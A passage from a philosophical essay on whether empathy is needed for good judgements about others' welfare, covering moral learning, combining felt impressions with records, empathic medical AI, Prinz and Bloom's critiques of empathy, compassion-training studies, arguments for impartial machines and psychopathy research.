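Many psychologists have treated moral intuitions as quick, automatic responses to certain situations. In *The affective dog and its rational tale* (2014), Railton argues that brain research increasingly points to a more capable system, one that is flexible and learns. Blumenthal-Barby reports in *In Defense of Intuition* that Railton made the same case in a 2016 lecture at Rice University, where he challenged the widespread distrust of intuitive responses in the social sciences.

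The simplest textbook rule for learning of this kind is:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (outcome − old estimate)

Here α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly the learner changes her mind. Suppose that short, flat letters make the official only slightly uneasy, as if she rated the writers' hardship at 20 out of 100. A colleague visits one of them and finds hardship of 60. If α is 0.25, the official's unease at the next flat letter should match a hardship of 30, and after a second visit with the same result, 37.5. Railton's view doesn't depend on this exact rule, only on the idea that her unease can become more accurate without her ever working out why the writers of flat letters are worse off than they seem.

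This is a better defence of feeling than the claim that people should trust their gut. An experienced official's dread may summarise hundreds of cases, including details she could not list. But the rule works only if she finds out what happened. A player in the gambling task sees the result of every card immediately, while an official who refuses a claim may never hear of the claimant again. If she hears only from people who complain, she will learn to worry about them, and her feelings could be badly wrong about everyone else even if her learning system is excellent.

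### Feelings that respond to the wrong things

The philosopher Peter Singer and the psychologist Joshua Greene have argued that some moral feelings respond to features that don't matter morally. Their best-known example is a pair of imaginary cases in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. Most people think it acceptable to flip a switch that sends the trolley down another track, where it will kill one person. But most think it wrong to push a large man off a footbridge into its path, although this would also kill one person to save five. Greene's research linked the judgment against pushing to a stronger emotional reaction. Singer suggested that we evolved an aversion to pushing but not to flipping switches because our ancestors could harm each other only at close range.

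The argument is that if the extra feeling comes from the killer using his hands, and using one's hands doesn't affect how wrong a killing is, then the extra feeling is no evidence that pushing is worse. The same reasoning would apply to an official who felt more for a claimant because they were sitting face to face.

The first premise is a matter for psychology, but the second is a moral judgement, which no experiment can establish. Critics of the footbridge argument can reject that judgement, or deny that the feeling responds only to using one's hands. People have reason to fear a man who is willing to throw strangers off bridges, and an aversion to pushing might reflect that. Singer would answer that we use reason, not another feeling, to judge which features matter. Even if he is right, the argument discredits a feeling only where an irrelevant feature produces it. It gives no reason to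 distrust the official's alarm at a letter from a man who hasn't eaten for two days, because hunger plainly affects the man's welfare.

Scoring programs can also respond to something irrelevant. If one gives claimants fewer points because of their postcode, the usual remedy is to correct the program, not to give up on calculation. *The Role of Empathy in Critical Reasoning* attributes a similar attitude to Kant, who thought people had a duty to seek out the poor and the sick instead of avoiding them, partly to cultivate their own sympathy. The paper interprets this duty as a deliberate correction for sympathy's tendency to miss some people.

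Greene (2017) also replies to Railton that moral philosophy should help solve moral problems, which arise mostly where people disagree or feel torn. In such cases he expects even well-trained intuitions to fail often. *Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect* similarly argues that an intuition's sophisticated origin doesn't entitle philosophers to rely on it without some reason to think it trustworthy. Both points seem right, but they don't rule out relying on feelings in more ordinary work. Nobody gets feedback on whether to sacrifice one person for five, but a nurse may get feedback every week on whether a patient who says she is "managing" is actually in trouble.

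### Combining a felt impression with records

An invented example can show exactly when a feeling is worth having. Suppose a hospital wants to know how much welfare a patient has lost since an operation, on a scale from 0 to 100. From records of his prescriptions, clinic visits and missed shifts, it estimates the loss at 40. An interviewer spends an hour with him and feels that the loss is 70.

Both figures contain errors. The variance of an estimate is the average squared size of its error when it is right on average. Say that it is 100 for the records and 200 for the impression, so that the records typically miss by about 10 points and the impression by about 14. If the two errors are independent and neither source runs high or low on average, the best weighted average gives each source a weight proportional to one divided by its variance. The records get two thirds of the weight and the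 impression one third:

(2/3 × 40) + (1/3 × 70) = 50

The variance of this combined estimate is 1 ÷ (1/100 + 1/200), or about 67, compared with 100 for the records alone. The hospital gets a more accurate estimate by including the interviewer's judgment, even though her judgment is less accurate than the records.

Now suppose the hospital has compared her past impressions with how patients turned out to be doing, and knows that they run 15 points too high. It should subtract 15 from her 70 and combine the remaining 55 with the records:

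(2/3 × 40) + (1/3 × 55) = 45

The correction costs nothing in accuracy. Her impression is biased, but it adds as much information as an unbiased one would.

If nobody had discovered the bias, the hospital would use 50, which would be 5 points too high on average. The average squared error would then be about 67 + 25 = 92, still slightly better than using the records alone. With an undiscovered bias of 30, the error would be about 67 + 100 = 167, and the hospital would have done better to ignore her impression. A hospital that has no idea how large the bias is can't tell which case it is in, so it has no good reason to expect her impression to improve its estimate.

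The two sources must also have different errors. Suppose the interviewer read the file before she met the patient, and her impression repeats the file's error and adds an independent error of her own, with a variance of 100. The variance of her impression is still 200, but the best estimate is now 40, because her impression is only a noisier version of what the hospital already knew.

A biased feeling can therefore add information if someone knows its bias and its errors differ from those in the records. Real biases are harder to correct than a constant 15, because the same interviewer might overrate patients who cry and underrate those who make jokes. To correct her ratings, someone would have to know how she responds to each kind of patient. The arithmetic would be the same, however, if the 70 had come from a questionnaire or a machine without feelings.

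### Must a judge of suffering have suffered?

Many people will feel that the arithmetic leaves something out. A machine can assign 70 to a patient's suffering, they may say, but it has no idea what the 70 stands for. Their argument could go like this:

1. How bad a state is depends at least partly on what it is like to be in it.
2. Nobody can know what a state is like without having been in that state or a similar one.
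3. A machine that has never suffered has not been in any such state.
4. So it does not know how bad suffering is, and it will misjudge how much suffering should count.

*The Role of Empathy in Critical Reasoning* defends a version of this view for medical AI. It cites the philosopher Samuel Gorovitz's observation that doctors who fall ill seldom learn new medical facts, but do learn what it feels like to be a patient. The doctor's experience needn't be the same as the patient's, only close enough for the doctor to imagine the patient's point of view. The paper argues that a machine will struggle to judge which possible illnesses are too dangerous to leave unchecked and which treatment to try first, because it has no fears or hopes of its own to start from.

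One of the paper's examples is a patient deciding whether to have chemotherapy. Without it, he will probably die in six months. With it, he will probably die within two weeks but has a small chance of living much longer. Predicting his chances doesn't settle what he should do, because that depends on how he values the extra months and the gamble. A machine could ask him, but according to the paper, one without empathy would probably neither realise that it needed to ask nor understand what the answer meant.

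Some of the paper's evidence is weak. The paper links a lack of empathy to limits such as those on IDx-DR, a program that regulators have approved to detect only one eye disease, and only in people with diabetes. A simpler explanation is that regulators approve a product for the use its makers have tested. The paper also relies on the poor performance of a 2022 prototype that gave ethical advice using 20 input parameters, which is little evidence about a language model that can question a patient at length. It concedes that it has not proven that empathy is the only way to get the information.

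The larger difficulty is in the last step of the argument. "Knowing how bad suffering is" can mean knowing what it is like, or knowing how much worse it makes a life and what would be worth giving up to avoid it. A doctor who has never had a kidney stone doesn't know what one is like. But if patients who have had both a kidney stone and a broken arm tell her that the stone was far worse, and that they would give up almost anything to avoid another, she knows enough to decide whom to treat first. Experience can even mislead a doctor whose own kidney stone was mild, because she may think that her patients exaggerate.

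Testimony about pain depends on someone having felt it, so in this sense information about suffering does come from feeling. That doesn't mean everyone who uses the information must have felt the pain too, just as a historian needn't have been at the battle. *Moral Experience* describes a related dispute about moral knowledge in general. Rationalists think experience matters only because we learn from it what the world is like, whereas moral empiricists think experiencing particular situations can reveal moral truths that reasoning alone would miss. An empiricist could argue that the doctor lacks some moral knowledge about kidney stones, but to show that she will decide badly, he would need to identify a choice that this knowledge would change.

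### Attunement in the clinic

In medicine, another reason to want a listener who feels is that patients may tell her more. Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather (2021), in *In principle obstacles for empathic AI*, describe clinical empathy as imagining, guided by emotion, what a particular moment means to a patient. They argue that it improves care in three ways. Patients reveal more of their history to doctors who seem attuned to them. A patient may begin with a hint, saying anxiously that a headache "just kept coming back", and go on only if the doctor seems to grasp that this matters. Patients are also more likely to follow treatment, because they trust a doctor who seems worried when they describe something worrying. Finally, cancer patients cope better with a diagnosis if they sense that the doctor is emotionally with them as they hear it.

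The point about history complicates the claim that a decision-maker could use testimony instead of feeling, because testimony is useful only if people give it. The man who apologises three times for troubling the office may never mention that he has stopped buying food. If he doesn't, that information won't be in his file, and a machine that reads the file won't have it either.

The paper concludes from this that empathic AI is either impossible or unethical. It argues that empathic AI is impossible because a machine has no emotional resonance and no intention to help that could direct its attention to the patient, and that imitating empathy would be unethical because it misleads patients and lowers their expectations of human care.

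But their argument doesn't require the clinician to have any particular inner experience. They write that the person receiving empathy may well need to feel something, but that the provider "needs no qualitative states", meaning states that feel like something to be in. The provider does need to follow the patient's emotional shifts attentively, within an exchange between emotional beings. This seems to conflict with other passages, in which they root empathy in conscious biological experience. All three benefits they list depend on what the *patient* perceives. The studies they cite are about human clinicians, and some of their findings are correlations. Doctors whom patients find empathic may differ from their colleagues in other ways, such as having more time.

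If perception produces the benefits, a machine that patients perceive as attentive might produce some of them. According to *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings*, people sometimes perceive AI systems as more empathic than human practitioners, at least in text. It also notes that health care usually defines empathy as understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding, so requiring AI to feel as well sets a higher standard than the profession normally applies. *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy*, however, predicts that patients will probably not experience a machine's expressions of shared feeling as they would a person's, because the machine does not share the feeling.

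Whether an AI's lack of empathy matters may depend on the task. *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (2024) distinguishes care assistance, where users mainly need help, from mental health therapy and long-term treatment of chronic illness, where feeling cared for is linked to better health. A patient who wants to know that somebody is worried about him may stop talking when he learns that nobody is, though an ashamed patient might find it easier to talk for the same reason.

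### The same information from other sources

If the official's dread is accurate, something must have made it so, perhaps the man's apologies, the date of the hospital stay, or the sentence about not sleeping. She may be unable to say which, and the feeling may be her only practical way to use all these clues at once. But the information was in the letter before she felt anything. A system that could detect the same clues and had learned what they usually mean could reach the same estimate without dread. Researchers have found emotion-related patterns inside a language model that respond to a dangerous drug dose, whether or not the model feels anything.

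Testimony, behaviour and records each have gaps. Schwarz and Strack (1999) argue that people judge how happy they are on the spot, from whatever comes to mind, rather than reporting a stable inner state. O'Donnell and colleagues shifted such reports by a point by asking a single question, although the weather studies suggest that many passing influences have little effect. Behaviour can correct for some of this. For example, a man who says he is fine but has sold his bed is probably not fine. Records cover years that an interview can't, but they mostly contain what somebody thought worth writing down.

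A felt impression is most useful when the other sources of information about a person are all wrong in the same direction. Suppose a patient plays down his pain on every form, so his doctor records little of it and the pharmacy dispenses little for it. The form, the medical notes and the pharmacy record will all understate his pain, and a machine that treats them as independent evidence will produce a wrong estimate with too much confidence. An interviewer who watches him lower himself into a chair may feel at once that something is badly wrong. Her advantage is that she saw him move. A machine with access to video of him might have detected the problem too, but one that reads only the file would need somebody to record how he moved.

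## The case that empathy is a poor moral guide

A feeling can be good evidence about one person and still be a poor basis for dividing help among many. The official may be right to take her dread as a sign that the man with the stopped payments is in trouble, but she feels nothing for the claimants whose letters she hasn't opened. Jesse Prinz argues in his two 2011 papers that moral judgement does not need shared feeling and often goes better without it. The psychologist Paul Bloom made a similar case to a wider public in his book *Against Empathy* (2016). Both mean affective empathy. Neither recommends coldness, since Prinz thinks morality rests on other emotions and Bloom prefers compassion guided by reasoning.

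### Approval and blame without shared feeling

Prinz is a sentimentalist, meaning he thinks moral judgements rest on feelings. Like Hume, he holds that to judge an act wrong is to feel disapproval of it. But he denies that this disapproval is a feeling shared with somebody else, or that it has to come from one.

Suppose a neighbour pays off the claimant's arrears. The claimant feels grateful, and the neighbour may have acted out of pity, but somebody who hears the story and approves feels admiration instead. Disapproval follows the same pattern. The victim of a robbery may feel exposed and hopeless, while a witness feels angry with the robber. Prinz points out that a witness can be angry with a pickpocket before the victim has noticed the theft, so the witness's anger need not come from the victim. If this is right, empathy is not a component of moral judgement, and Hume and Slote were both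 wrong about what approval consists of.

Prinz also denies that empathy is a necessary cause of moral judgement. People condemn tax evasion without picturing anyone it harms, and they call Nero a despot without thinking of any particular Roman. A theft victim is outraged on his own behalf, and it makes little sense to say he empathises with himself. Prinz argues that people learn to react to types of action, so once they classify an act as stealing, they disapprove of it without having to think about suffering. These examples count against only the stronger of Kauppinen's two claims. People may still have come to condemn stealing partly because they empathised with its victims.

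Prinz proposes replacing empathy with a set of emotions that psychologists have linked to different kinds of wrong. People feel anger when someone does harm or violates rights, disgust at acts they see as polluting the body, and contempt for offences against the community, such as graffiti in a public park. They feel guilt about their own wrongs and admiration for good deeds. He thinks these emotions extend to more distant people than empathy does because they respond to types of action. Someone can be furious about a genocide on another continent without being able to picture any of the victims.

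But anger and disgust can mislead people too, as one of Prinz's own examples shows. To prove that people can act on moral judgements without empathy, he cites conservatives who campaigned against gay marriage out of disgust. The example does prove that, but it gives little reason to trust disgust as a guide. Persson and Savulescu add that adults can teach children to feel outrage at people who work on Sundays as easily as at thieves. To explain why only the thief does wrong, someone has to ask whether the act harms anybody or leaves them unjustly worse off, which means thinking about victims. Prinz recommends against thinking about particular victims because it invites bias. Anger also doesn't help when nobody has done wrong. If the claimant had fallen ill and the office had made no mistake, he would need help just as badly, but the official would have nobody to be angry with.

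*Why Does Empathy Matter for Morality?* (2019) challenges Prinz to explain why partiality should disqualify empathy but not emotions in general. He had argued that empathy's bias is built in because it links two individuals, and that anger and guilt may be partial only because empathy has influenced them. The second claim is a guess, and it has counterexamples. Persson and Savulescu mention the anger people feel towards an opponent who has beaten them in a fair game, which plainly doesn't come from feeling what somebody else feels. These objections show that Prinz's replacements for empathy also need supervision, but they don't show that empathy is a good moral guide.

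### Whether children need empathy to become moral

Prinz thinks that children could learn morality without empathy. Suppose a teacher catches a girl hitting a boy. Depending on the punishment, the girl will feel frightened, sad or ashamed, and she may worry that her parents will love her less. She also sees how angry the adults are and copies their anger the next time someone else hits a child. She comes to feel bad about hitting, though she may have stopped thinking about the boy as soon as the punishment began.

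Passos-Ferreira replies that imitation can't explain this much. A child can copy fear or anger because people's faces show them. Guilt is harder to copy, because a face doesn't show what the guilt is about or what it moves the person to do. On this view, the girl has to imagine how the blow felt to the boy, and how he and others now see her. The reply is plausible, since a girl who learned only from punishment might learn only not to get caught. But much of the supporting evidence consists of correlations between empathy and helpful behaviour, and Prinz accepts that these correlations exist.

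Passos-Ferreira also thinks Prinz defines empathy too narrowly. Her definition covers both sharing an emotion that one perceives in someone else and imagining an emotion that one can't perceive. *Why Does Empathy Matter for Morality?* similarly objects that Prinz requires the two people's emotions to match, which excludes much of what psychologists study as empathy. Prinz says he doesn't mind if his critics call concern "empathy". A wider definition makes it easier to show that "empathy" matters, but only because it includes abilities that Prinz never attacked. Passos-Ferreira's account of guilt defends imagining another person's point of view at least as much as feeling what that person feels.

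She also limits her claim to human beings. She accepts that there could be moral systems whose members make moral judgements without empathy, so her argument, like Borg's, doesn't extend to machines.

### Noticing harm and justifying a verdict

Prinz grants that empathy sometimes reveals a wrong that people would otherwise miss. For example, if he says something hurtful and senses the other person's distress, he may realise that he should not have said it. But the other person could also tell him so. Prinz also thinks empathy is unreliable, for three reasons.

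- People who share someone's distress may withdraw or become defensive, and then think less clearly about what to do.
- They share more of it with people who are close or similar to them. Someone who judged wrongs by empathy would blame a friend's insensitive husband more than a murderous dictator abroad.
- A person's distress doesn't show that anyone has wronged him. A fraudster will also be upset when the office stops his payments.

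Empathy is also easy to manipulate. Prinz cites mock-jury research in which jurors recommended harsher sentences when the victim was visibly emotional and lighter ones when the defendant showed regret. Some victims are better than others at showing their feelings, and this has little to do with how badly they were hurt.

Passos-Ferreira's best counterexample, taken from the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, is an intensive care unit for babies. A baby can't tell anyone that it is in pain, so the staff can't rely on asking, as Prinz proposes. They have to imagine what treatment is like for the baby. Passos-Ferreira makes the same point about unconscious patients and people who can't express their wishes because of illness or disability. These cases show a real limit to testimony, but it doesn't follow that the staff have to share the baby's pain. They can also use its heart rate, its cries and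 their experience of other babies. The example supports careful imagination more than affective empathy.

Prinz argues that the harm an act does makes it wrong, not an observer's feelings about the harm. On this view, empathy doesn't justify a moral verdict, even though people often defend one by saying, "Imagine how he felt." If a supervisor asks the official why she restored the payments, she should mention the two months of arrears and the missing notice. Her dread may have drawn her attention to these facts, but it isn't a further reason. The replies to Prinz do little to weaken this argument. A defender of empathy can accept it and still say that people need empathy to notice the facts, so the dispute returns to whether empathy is reliable.

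### Whether empathy moves people to act

Prinz also denies that empathy is the main motive for moral action. He cites evidence that it makes people more helpful only when helping requires little or no sacrifice. Someone who feels for a homeless man may give him loose change, but will not buy him lunch. Batson's best-known experiments seem to show the opposite. The experimenters encouraged participants to empathise with another person, and some then chose to take electric shocks themselves rather than watch that person take them. Prinz suspects that these participants had mixed motives, expecting to feel guilty if they refused and good about themselves if they agreed. Batson had found that neither motive alone explained the results, but according to Prinz he had not ruled out that the two worked together.

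Prinz thinks that guilt and happiness move people more than empathy does. Persson and Savulescu discuss one of his examples, a 1972 experiment in which almost nine in ten people who had just found a dime in a phone booth helped a passer-by pick up dropped papers, compared with one in 25 of those who hadn't. But only 41 people took part, and later attempts to repeat the experiment failed, so it is weak evidence. Persson and Savulescu think Prinz's account of guilt is backward. A woman expects to feel guilty about stealing only if she already thinks that stealing is wrong. On Prinz's own theory, that judgement is enough to move her, so the expected guilt isn't needed to explain why she doesn't steal.

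Persson and Savulescu's main objection is that Prinz can't hold both that empathy motivates people weakly and that it leads them to favour some people unfairly. They argue that if empathy makes people move one patient up a waiting list, as in an experiment Prinz cites, it must motivate them. But the two claims are easier to reconcile than Persson and Savulescu allow. Participants who moved a patient up the list gave up nothing themselves, because it was other patients who had to wait longer. Empathy could be too weak to make people give away much of their own money and still be strong enough to influence how they distribute someone else's. An official who allocates public money is in this position, so empathy could bias her decisions even if it is as weak a motive as Prinz says.

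### Bloom's spotlight

Bloom compares empathy to a spotlight because it focuses on a few people in the here and now and leaves out anyone we do not or cannot empathise with. According to Persson and Savulescu, who quote his book at length, he gives several reasons why this narrow focus makes empathy a bad guide.

Bloom says that nobody can empathise with more than one or two people at once, so a person's feeling doesn't grow with the number of victims. People also empathise more readily with those who are nearby, familiar or similar to them, which in his view encourages parochialism and racism. Empathy is also short-sighted, because parents can feel for the one child whom a vaccine has made ill, but not for the unknown children who would have caught the disease without it. And it can lead to violence, because people who feel for a victim may become more eager to hurt whoever they think is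 responsible.

Persson and Savulescu accept most of this but reject the last charge. They argue that the wish to punish comes from an older tendency to strike back at those who harm us or people we care about. Empathy with the victim strengthens this anger but doesn't cause it, and empathy with the offender can restrain it.

Bloom's alternative is compassion, which he thinks is more diffuse than empathy. People can normally say they are concerned about millions of malaria victims, but it would be odd to say they empathise with them all. But concern has a similar bias, as Persson and Savulescu argue and Batson's experiments on unfair helping suggest. People may say they are concerned about millions and still feel more concern for a single person they can identify.

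Bloom's case therefore depends heavily on reasoning. If compassion needs reasoning to account for distance and numbers, reasoning could perhaps correct empathy in the same way. Bloom also prefers compassion because he thinks it can last, whereas empathy wears people out. In his view, a doctor who felt every patient's pain would soon be too exhausted to treat anyone.

### Training people to feel with others or for them

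Bloom's evidence for this comes largely from the neuroscientist Tania Singer, her colleague Olga Klimecki and others. Singer's review of the field, *A neuroscience perspective on the plasticity of the social and relational brain* (2025), describes how the work began with a single subject, the Buddhist monk and former molecular biologist Matthieu Ricard. He lay in a brain scanner and thought about neglected children in an orphanage, whom he had seen in a documentary the day before. When he meditated on compassion for them, he reported warmth and a wish to help, and activity rose in brain regions associated with reward and positive feelings. When he tried only to share their pain, he became very distressed, and activity rose in regions that usually respond when people see others suffer. He recovered when he went back to meditating on compassion.

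The researchers then turned to people who had never meditated. In *Differential pattern of functional brain plasticity after compassion and empathy training* (2013), one group trained first in empathy, or sharing other people's feelings, and then in compassion, while a control group trained their memory. Both groups watched videos of people suffering and rated their own feelings. After empathy training, the first group felt worse during the videos, and activity increased in their anterior insula and anterior midcingulate cortex, two regions involved in empathy for pain. After compassion training, their negative feelings fell back to the original level, their positive feelings increased, and activity rose in a separate network of brain regions. *Functional Neural Plasticity and Associated Changes in Positive Affect After Compassion Training*, an earlier study by Klimecki, Leiberg and colleagues,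 also compared compassion training with memory training and reported more positive feeling after compassion training.

These results are interesting but modest. According to *A Systematic Review of Associations between Amount of Meditation Practice and Outcomes*, the study of both kinds of training had 25 women in the trained group and 28 in the control group, and the researchers did not assign them at random. Each course lasted six hours on one day, plus practice at home, and the women who practised more did not show larger effects. Everyone in the trained group learned empathy before compassion, so the study can't show how compassion training would have affected people who hadn't first learned to share pain. The women who had practised warm feelings may also have reported them partly because they knew what the course was for.

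The study also measured how the women felt, not whether they made better decisions. It supports Bloom's claim that sharing others' suffering is unpleasant and that compassion may be easier to sustain, but it provides no evidence that compassion leads people to take proper account of how many others are affected or to treat strangers fairly.

Singer's ReSource project provides some evidence about how longer training affects behaviour. It followed 332 people without meditation experience, most of whom trained in three-month modules for up to nine months. One module taught attention, one taught care and compassion, and one taught people to take others' perspectives. Only the module on care made participants behave more altruistically, while the one on perspectives made them better at working out what others think. This fits Bloom's view that understanding people is different from being moved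 to help them. But the project had no module on shared feeling alone, so it did not compare compassion with the kind of empathy he criticises.

Singer also reports that untrained people usually respond to suffering with empathy first and compassion afterwards, though experts such as Ricard can go straight to compassion. Ricard seems to be a counterexample to Persson and Savulescu's claim that concern depends on empathy, but they could reply that he relies on habits he formed earlier. They say the same about someone who pulls a stranger out of the path of a bus before having time to imagine anything. That person acts from a standing wish to help, which may have developed from many earlier occasions of empathy.

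### Directing empathy on purpose

Persson and Savulescu think people should reform empathy, not remove it, because the vivid imagining they call empathy can be deliberate. Suppose the official notices that she feels little for a claimant who is dirty and rude. She can ask herself whether his suffering matters less because he smells, conclude that it doesn't, and try to imagine his week. She will probably care more about him, which may make her more willing to correct herself again.

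Persson and Savulescu suggest a similar remedy for empathy's insensitivity to large numbers. Someone judging forty-one claims can imagine one claimant's hardship and remind herself that each of the other forty has a life just as real. She won't feel forty-one times as much, and Persson and Savulescu admit that deliberate empathy never removes the bias completely. They still think it is better than having no empathy, which they fear could leave people unconcerned even about their own future selves. A smoker, for example, may know that lung cancer would be terrible but keep smoking until he vividly imagines having it.

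Prinz expects little from this sort of correction. He calls Hume's general point of view bad psychology, because people rarely adopt it and empathy probably stops them. He thinks empathy can never reach everyone in need, and that attention to individuals distracts people from problems that need large-scale solutions. He would rather people calculate which policies do the most good with "empathetic blinders on". Persson and Savulescu accept that this may be the best way to devise a policy but doubt that it will make people carry the policy out. Bloom partly agrees with them, writing that if he could design a child, he would hesitate to remove its empathy but would make sure that reasoning could direct and override it.

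Other psychologists defend affective empathy itself, arguing that people can control it. Jamil Zaki has argued that people choose when to empathise and can get better at it. In *Addressing the Empathy Deficit* (2014), Karina Schumann, Zaki and Carol Dweck found that people who believed empathy could be developed made more effort in situations where it was difficult. In *Empathy Is Hard Work* (2019), Daryl Cameron and colleagues had people choose repeatedly between a task that required empathy and one that did not. In 11 studies with 1,204 participants, people tended to avoid empathy and described it as effortful. They stopped avoiding it when the researchers led them to believe they were good at it. *Boosting Empathy and Compassion Through Mindfulness-Based and Socioemotional Dyadic Practice*, a trial of training by smartphone app, provides more direct evidence that empathy can be trained.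 Empathy and compassion both changed with the training, and compassion for others rose by 0.24 to 0.35 standard deviations, a small effect.

If empathy is partly a choice, its narrow focus may be less fixed than Bloom's comparison with a spotlight suggests. But people still need a reason to empathise with a stranger, and Cameron's participants mostly preferred not to empathise. Someone who chose to empathise only with her friends would be more partial than someone who never empathised. These studies show that people have some control over affective empathy, but not that they will use that control fairly.

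### Concern that comes from reasons

Rationalists think that a person can be moral, and have reason to care about others, without sharing anyone's feelings. Passos-Ferreira reports that the philosopher Jeanette Kennett, whose view goes back to Kant, cites the moral thinking of autistic people as evidence that moral agency can develop without empathy. Other researchers dispute that autistic people lack empathy.

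Thomas Nagel argued in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) that anyone can have a reason to help others without feeling for them. A woman who will need money next year has a reason to save now, even if she has no feelings about next year. She only has to recognise that her future self will be as real as her present one. Nagel thought she can likewise recognise that she is one person among others who are equally real. If her pain gives other people a reason to help her, their pain gives her a reason to help them. On this view the official does not need to feel the man's fear, or even like him, as long as she sees that his hunger counts for the same reason hers would.

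This account avoids the spotlight problem, because a reason to relieve hunger applies equally to all forty-one claimants. But it has difficulty explaining what would motivate people to act on that reason. Persson and Savulescu use the same comparison with one's own future to reach the opposite conclusion. They think people often know what would be best for them later but still don't do it unless they imagine the result. Nagel could reply that such people are irrational, but even if he is right, that does not move them to restore the payments.

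The legal philosopher Noel Struchiner applies a similar idea to courts. According to Passos-Ferreira, he argues that legal decisions should follow rules and not empathy, because empathy leads to errors and abuses. She replies that when rules conflict, a judge has to imagine how each possible decision would affect the people involved. But she admits that rationalists can give up biased emotions more easily than she or Prinz can, because rationalists can fall back on reasoning, while sentimentalists who gave up every biased emotion would have very little left.

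### The argument for an impartial machine

People who build or buy AI systems sometimes turn the case against empathy into a case for machines. The philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson and the computer scientist Michael Anderson made the argument in *Machine Ethics* (2007). They wrote that people get carried away by their emotions and then fail to follow moral principles, so having emotions can be a weakness. They accepted that an ethical machine must take people's suffering into account, but thought that it might do so without feeling anything. The argument runs roughly like this:

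1. People who decide about others' welfare often favour those who are close, similar or vivid, because of their feelings.
2. A machine has no feelings.
3. So it will not favour those people.
4. So its decisions will be more consistent and impartial than a person's.

Prinz's papers support this argument less than they might seem to. He holds that moral judgements consist of emotions such as anger and admiration, which would mean that a machine with no feelings could not make moral judgements. Bloom wants decisions to be guided by compassion as well as reasoning. Only the rationalists hold that a decision-maker needs neither empathy nor the other moral emotions.

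*Why Does Empathy Matter for Morality?* doubts even this. It imagines a robot that has learned moral principles, reasons with them and acts on its conclusions. The paper argues that morality would be "just another program" from the robot's point of view, and that a morally competent being must also care about others and feel bound by what they ask of it. This objection defends concern and responsiveness rather than shared feeling, and it is more about whether the robot is a moral agent than whether it decides well. But moral agency can affect decisions. If the man writes again to say that the decision was unfair, a decider that feels bound by his complaint has a reason to reopen his file, while the robot would do so only if its designers had given it a rule about complaints.

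The weakest point in the argument for machines is the step from 2 to 3, which assumes that a system without feelings also lacks the biases that feelings cause. But a bias can outlast the feeling that produced it. Suppose the office trains a program on ten years of the official's decisions. She gave more to people who wrote long, emotional letters, so the program learns to do the same without feeling sorry for anyone. Language models could acquire the same bias from the human writing they learn from, or from people who rate their answers during post-training. Only experiments can show how far they have done so.

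Step 4 also assumes that consistency and impartiality go together. The trained program might treat every flat two-line letter the same way and underpay everyone who wrote one, while the official, who was less consistent, might have telephoned one of them on a good day.

A machine could still have an advantage that doesn't depend on the faulty step. The office can give the program the same claim twice, once with a moving letter and once with a dull one, and compare the awards. It can't run this test on the official, because she would remember the first letter when she read the second.

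## How people with reduced empathy judge and act

If good decisions about other people's welfare depend on empathy, people with less empathy should make worse ones. Researchers have looked for this in people with psychopathy, who respond weakly to others' distress; in patients with damage to the front of the brain; and in autistic people, many of whom find it hard to work out what others think or feel. Some studies measured what people judge to be wrong, and others measured how they behave.

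These groups also differ from other people in more than empathy. Clinicians usually assess psychopathy with a checklist by the psychologist Robert Hare, which scores a person on 20 traits using interviews and records. Only one item covers lack of empathy, and it also covers callousness. Other items include impulsivity, lying, juvenile delinquency and several short marriages. If people with high scores judge or behave unusually, their lack of empathy is only one possible reason.

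### Moral rules and rules of etiquette

Wearing pyjamas to a restaurant breaks a convention, while hitting a waiter for no reason is morally wrong. The psychologist Elliot Turiel and his collaborators found that even three-year-olds treat such cases differently. Children usually think moral violations are more serious, and would still be wrong if an authority figure allowed them. In 1995 James Blair tested whether psychopaths draw the same distinction. He read short stories about both kinds of violation to ten psychopaths and ten other offenders in British secure hospitals, and asked whether each act was permissible, how serious it was, and whether it would be all right if no rule forbade it. The other offenders drew the distinction on all three questions, but the psychopaths did not draw it clearly on any. Many philosophers concluded that psychopaths don't really make moral judgements and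 only repeat other people's.

However, Eggers (2022), in *Are emotions necessary and sufficient for moral judgement*, points out that the psychopaths treated breaches of etiquette as moral wrongs, whereas this conclusion would lead one to expect the reverse. Blair suspected that men who hoped to be released were trying to look strict. In a follow-up study by Blair and colleagues, psychopaths rated moral violations as more serious than breaches of etiquette, but still did not distinguish between them on the other two questions.

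Philosophers sometimes report the result backwards. Nerantzi (2025), in *"All AIs are Psychopaths"?*, writes that psychopaths treat every wrong as a breach of convention. She quotes the reason some of them gave for not hitting a child: "It's not socially acceptable." This reason shows how they explained their answers, not how they rated the acts, though it does sound like a remark about etiquette.

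Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, changed the test so that nobody could do well by condemning everything. They gave 16 scenarios to 109 prisoners with varying degrees of psychopathy, told them that half of the acts were moral wrongs, and made them choose which. Total psychopathy score did not predict how well a prisoner did, although IQ and some individual psychopathic traits did. The study was much larger than Blair's, and its design removes the most obvious reason to distrust his result.

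A prisoner could still pass the forced-choice test by knowing what society condemns without agreeing with it. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes an online study that tried to separate knowledge from agreement. It asked some participants whether they themselves found an action acceptable, and others whether society would. If people with strong psychopathic traits only misread society's standards, their answers should have been equally unusual in both groups. The results suggested that they differ from other people both in how they understand society's standards and in what they personally accept.

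The task may also not measure moral understanding. The philosopher Neil Levy (2014) notes in *Psychopaths and blame* that the task's criteria don't always occur together. Pinching someone hurts them but is less serious than parking across the entrance to a motorway at rush hour. Boxers can permit each other to punch, though punching people is normally a moral matter. Eggers adds that a psychopath who says hitting someone would be wrong even with a teacher's permission seems to be making a moral judgement already, so it would be odd to use that answer as evidence that he can't make one.

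### Would you do it, and would it be right?

The other common test uses dilemmas like the trolley cases, in which harming one person would save several. Psychologists call the choice to save more people "utilitarian", after the moral theory that the best act is the one with the best consequences. They predicted that psychopaths would make this choice more often, because the thought of pushing a man off a footbridge should upset them less.

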